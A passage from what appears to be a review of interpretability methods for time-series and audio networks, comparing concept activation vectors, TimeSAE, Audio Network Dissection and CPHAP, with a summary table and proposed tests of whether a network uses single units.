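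On synthetic series where a wave appeared halfway through, the score was negative at first and became positive when the wave began. But because the score measures change, it is better at showing when a concept begins than how long it lasts. If a concept stays present for several days, the values may stop moving in its direction. In the hospital data, one patient's antibiotics score rose closer to the time of the kidney injury than to when the patient received the drugs, so the direction doesn't simply detect the prescription.

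The vectors describe directions, but we could use the same labelled windows to study single units. We could score each unit by how often its activation is higher in a window with the concept than in one without, as INVERT does with whole images. The permutation test would have to change, because the best of 256 units will look good by chance. After each shuffle, we would record the highest score that any unit reaches. A unit would count as a match only if its score before shuffling beat most of those highest scores.

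### Sparse features learned from the signal

*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to explain time-series models, trained on the recordings rather than on a layer's values. During training, the model under study has to give similar predictions for the original recording and the one that the autoencoder rebuilds from its features. On a synthetic dataset where the researchers knew which samples were important, they scored how well the explanations found those samples, with 1 being perfect. The score fell from 0.74 to 0.53 when they removed the requirement for similar predictions.

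After training, people can link the features to named concepts using a few labelled examples. A kernel classifier learns to tell the feature values of examples with the concept from those of random examples. Unlike a concept activation vector, it can draw a curved boundary. This helps when a concept occurs at both very high and very low levels of some value, because no single direction separates both extremes from the middle.

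Oublal and colleagues test whether the features matter by removing the relevant ones, rebuilding the recording and measuring how much the prediction changes. A larger change counts as a better explanation. Their method produced larger changes than ten other explanation methods in three of five tests, including one on human activities. A method called CounTS did slightly better on heart recordings and long jumps. However, a method could also score well by producing unrealistic recordings that disrupt any model.

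TimeSAE does not need access to a model's internal values, so it can be used on forecasting models available only through an online service. Because it does not use those values, its features provide no information about individual units. A model might respond strongly to a named feature of the signal while spreading that information over hundreds of units.

The study's new dataset may be more useful for network dissection than its method. It contains the body movements of elite long jumpers, and experts have labelled the run-up, take-off, flight and landing. These labels mark when each event happens, so we could compare them directly with the activation maps of single units.

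### Describing sound units in words

Units are easier to describe for sound than for most other signals, because models that describe recordings in words already exist. In 2024, Wu, Lin and Weng introduced Audio Network Dissection, which describes each unit by finding the clips that activate it most strongly and using a large language model to summarise what they have in common. The researchers also tried to make a network forget a chosen concept by removing units based on their descriptions.

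They report that training with labels gradually narrowed the range of sounds that units responded to, while self-supervised training encouraged polysemantic units. This agrees with the finding that image transformers trained with labels have more units specific to one group of classes.

A description of whole clips has the same weakness as a label on a whole photograph. If dogs bark in street recordings, a unit that responds to traffic might be described as a dog detector. We could reduce the problem by cutting out the stretches that activate the unit, as CPHAP does, and describing only those. This would work best in later layers, since a stretch of a few milliseconds from an early layer may be too short for a person or a model to recognise. The approach would also be hard to extend to a metal press or a bearing, because far fewer recordings of these have matching text.

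### How the methods compare

| Method | Is the result about a single unit? | Does it locate the pattern in time? | Does it supply a name? | Does it test use by the network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPHAP | Yes | Yes, to within a receptive field | No, it gives a shape | No |
| ECLAD-ts | No, a pattern across units | Yes | No | Partly, through small changes to the signal |
| CENDRe | No, a pattern across units | Yes, and in frequency | No, but experts may recognise a frequency band | Partly, through small changes to the signal |
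| Concept activation vectors | No, a direction | Partly, it shows when a concept begins | Yes, the researcher chooses it first | Partly, through small changes to a layer's values |
| TimeSAE | No, a feature of the signal | Yes | Yes, with some labelled examples | It tests the feature, not the units |
| Audio Network Dissection | Yes | No, it describes whole clips | Yes | Yes, by removing units |

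Only CPHAP and Audio Network Dissection describe single units. CPHAP shows where a unit's pattern occurs in the signal but doesn't name it, and Audio Network Dissection provides a name without a location. For signals without a suitable language model, an expert could instead name CPHAP's patterns and then mark them in a few new recordings, without seeing the unit's activations. This would test the name, which clustering alone cannot do, and the name would pass if the unit is active where the expert marked the pattern and quiet elsewhere.

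Testing whether the network uses a unit is the missing step, and it is easier to add because it needs no new labels. In the gesture network, one could remove unit 10 and measure the accuracy for each gesture separately. If the network uses the unit's W shape to recognise class 6, accuracy should fall most for that class, and the fall should be larger than when other units with similar average activation are removed.
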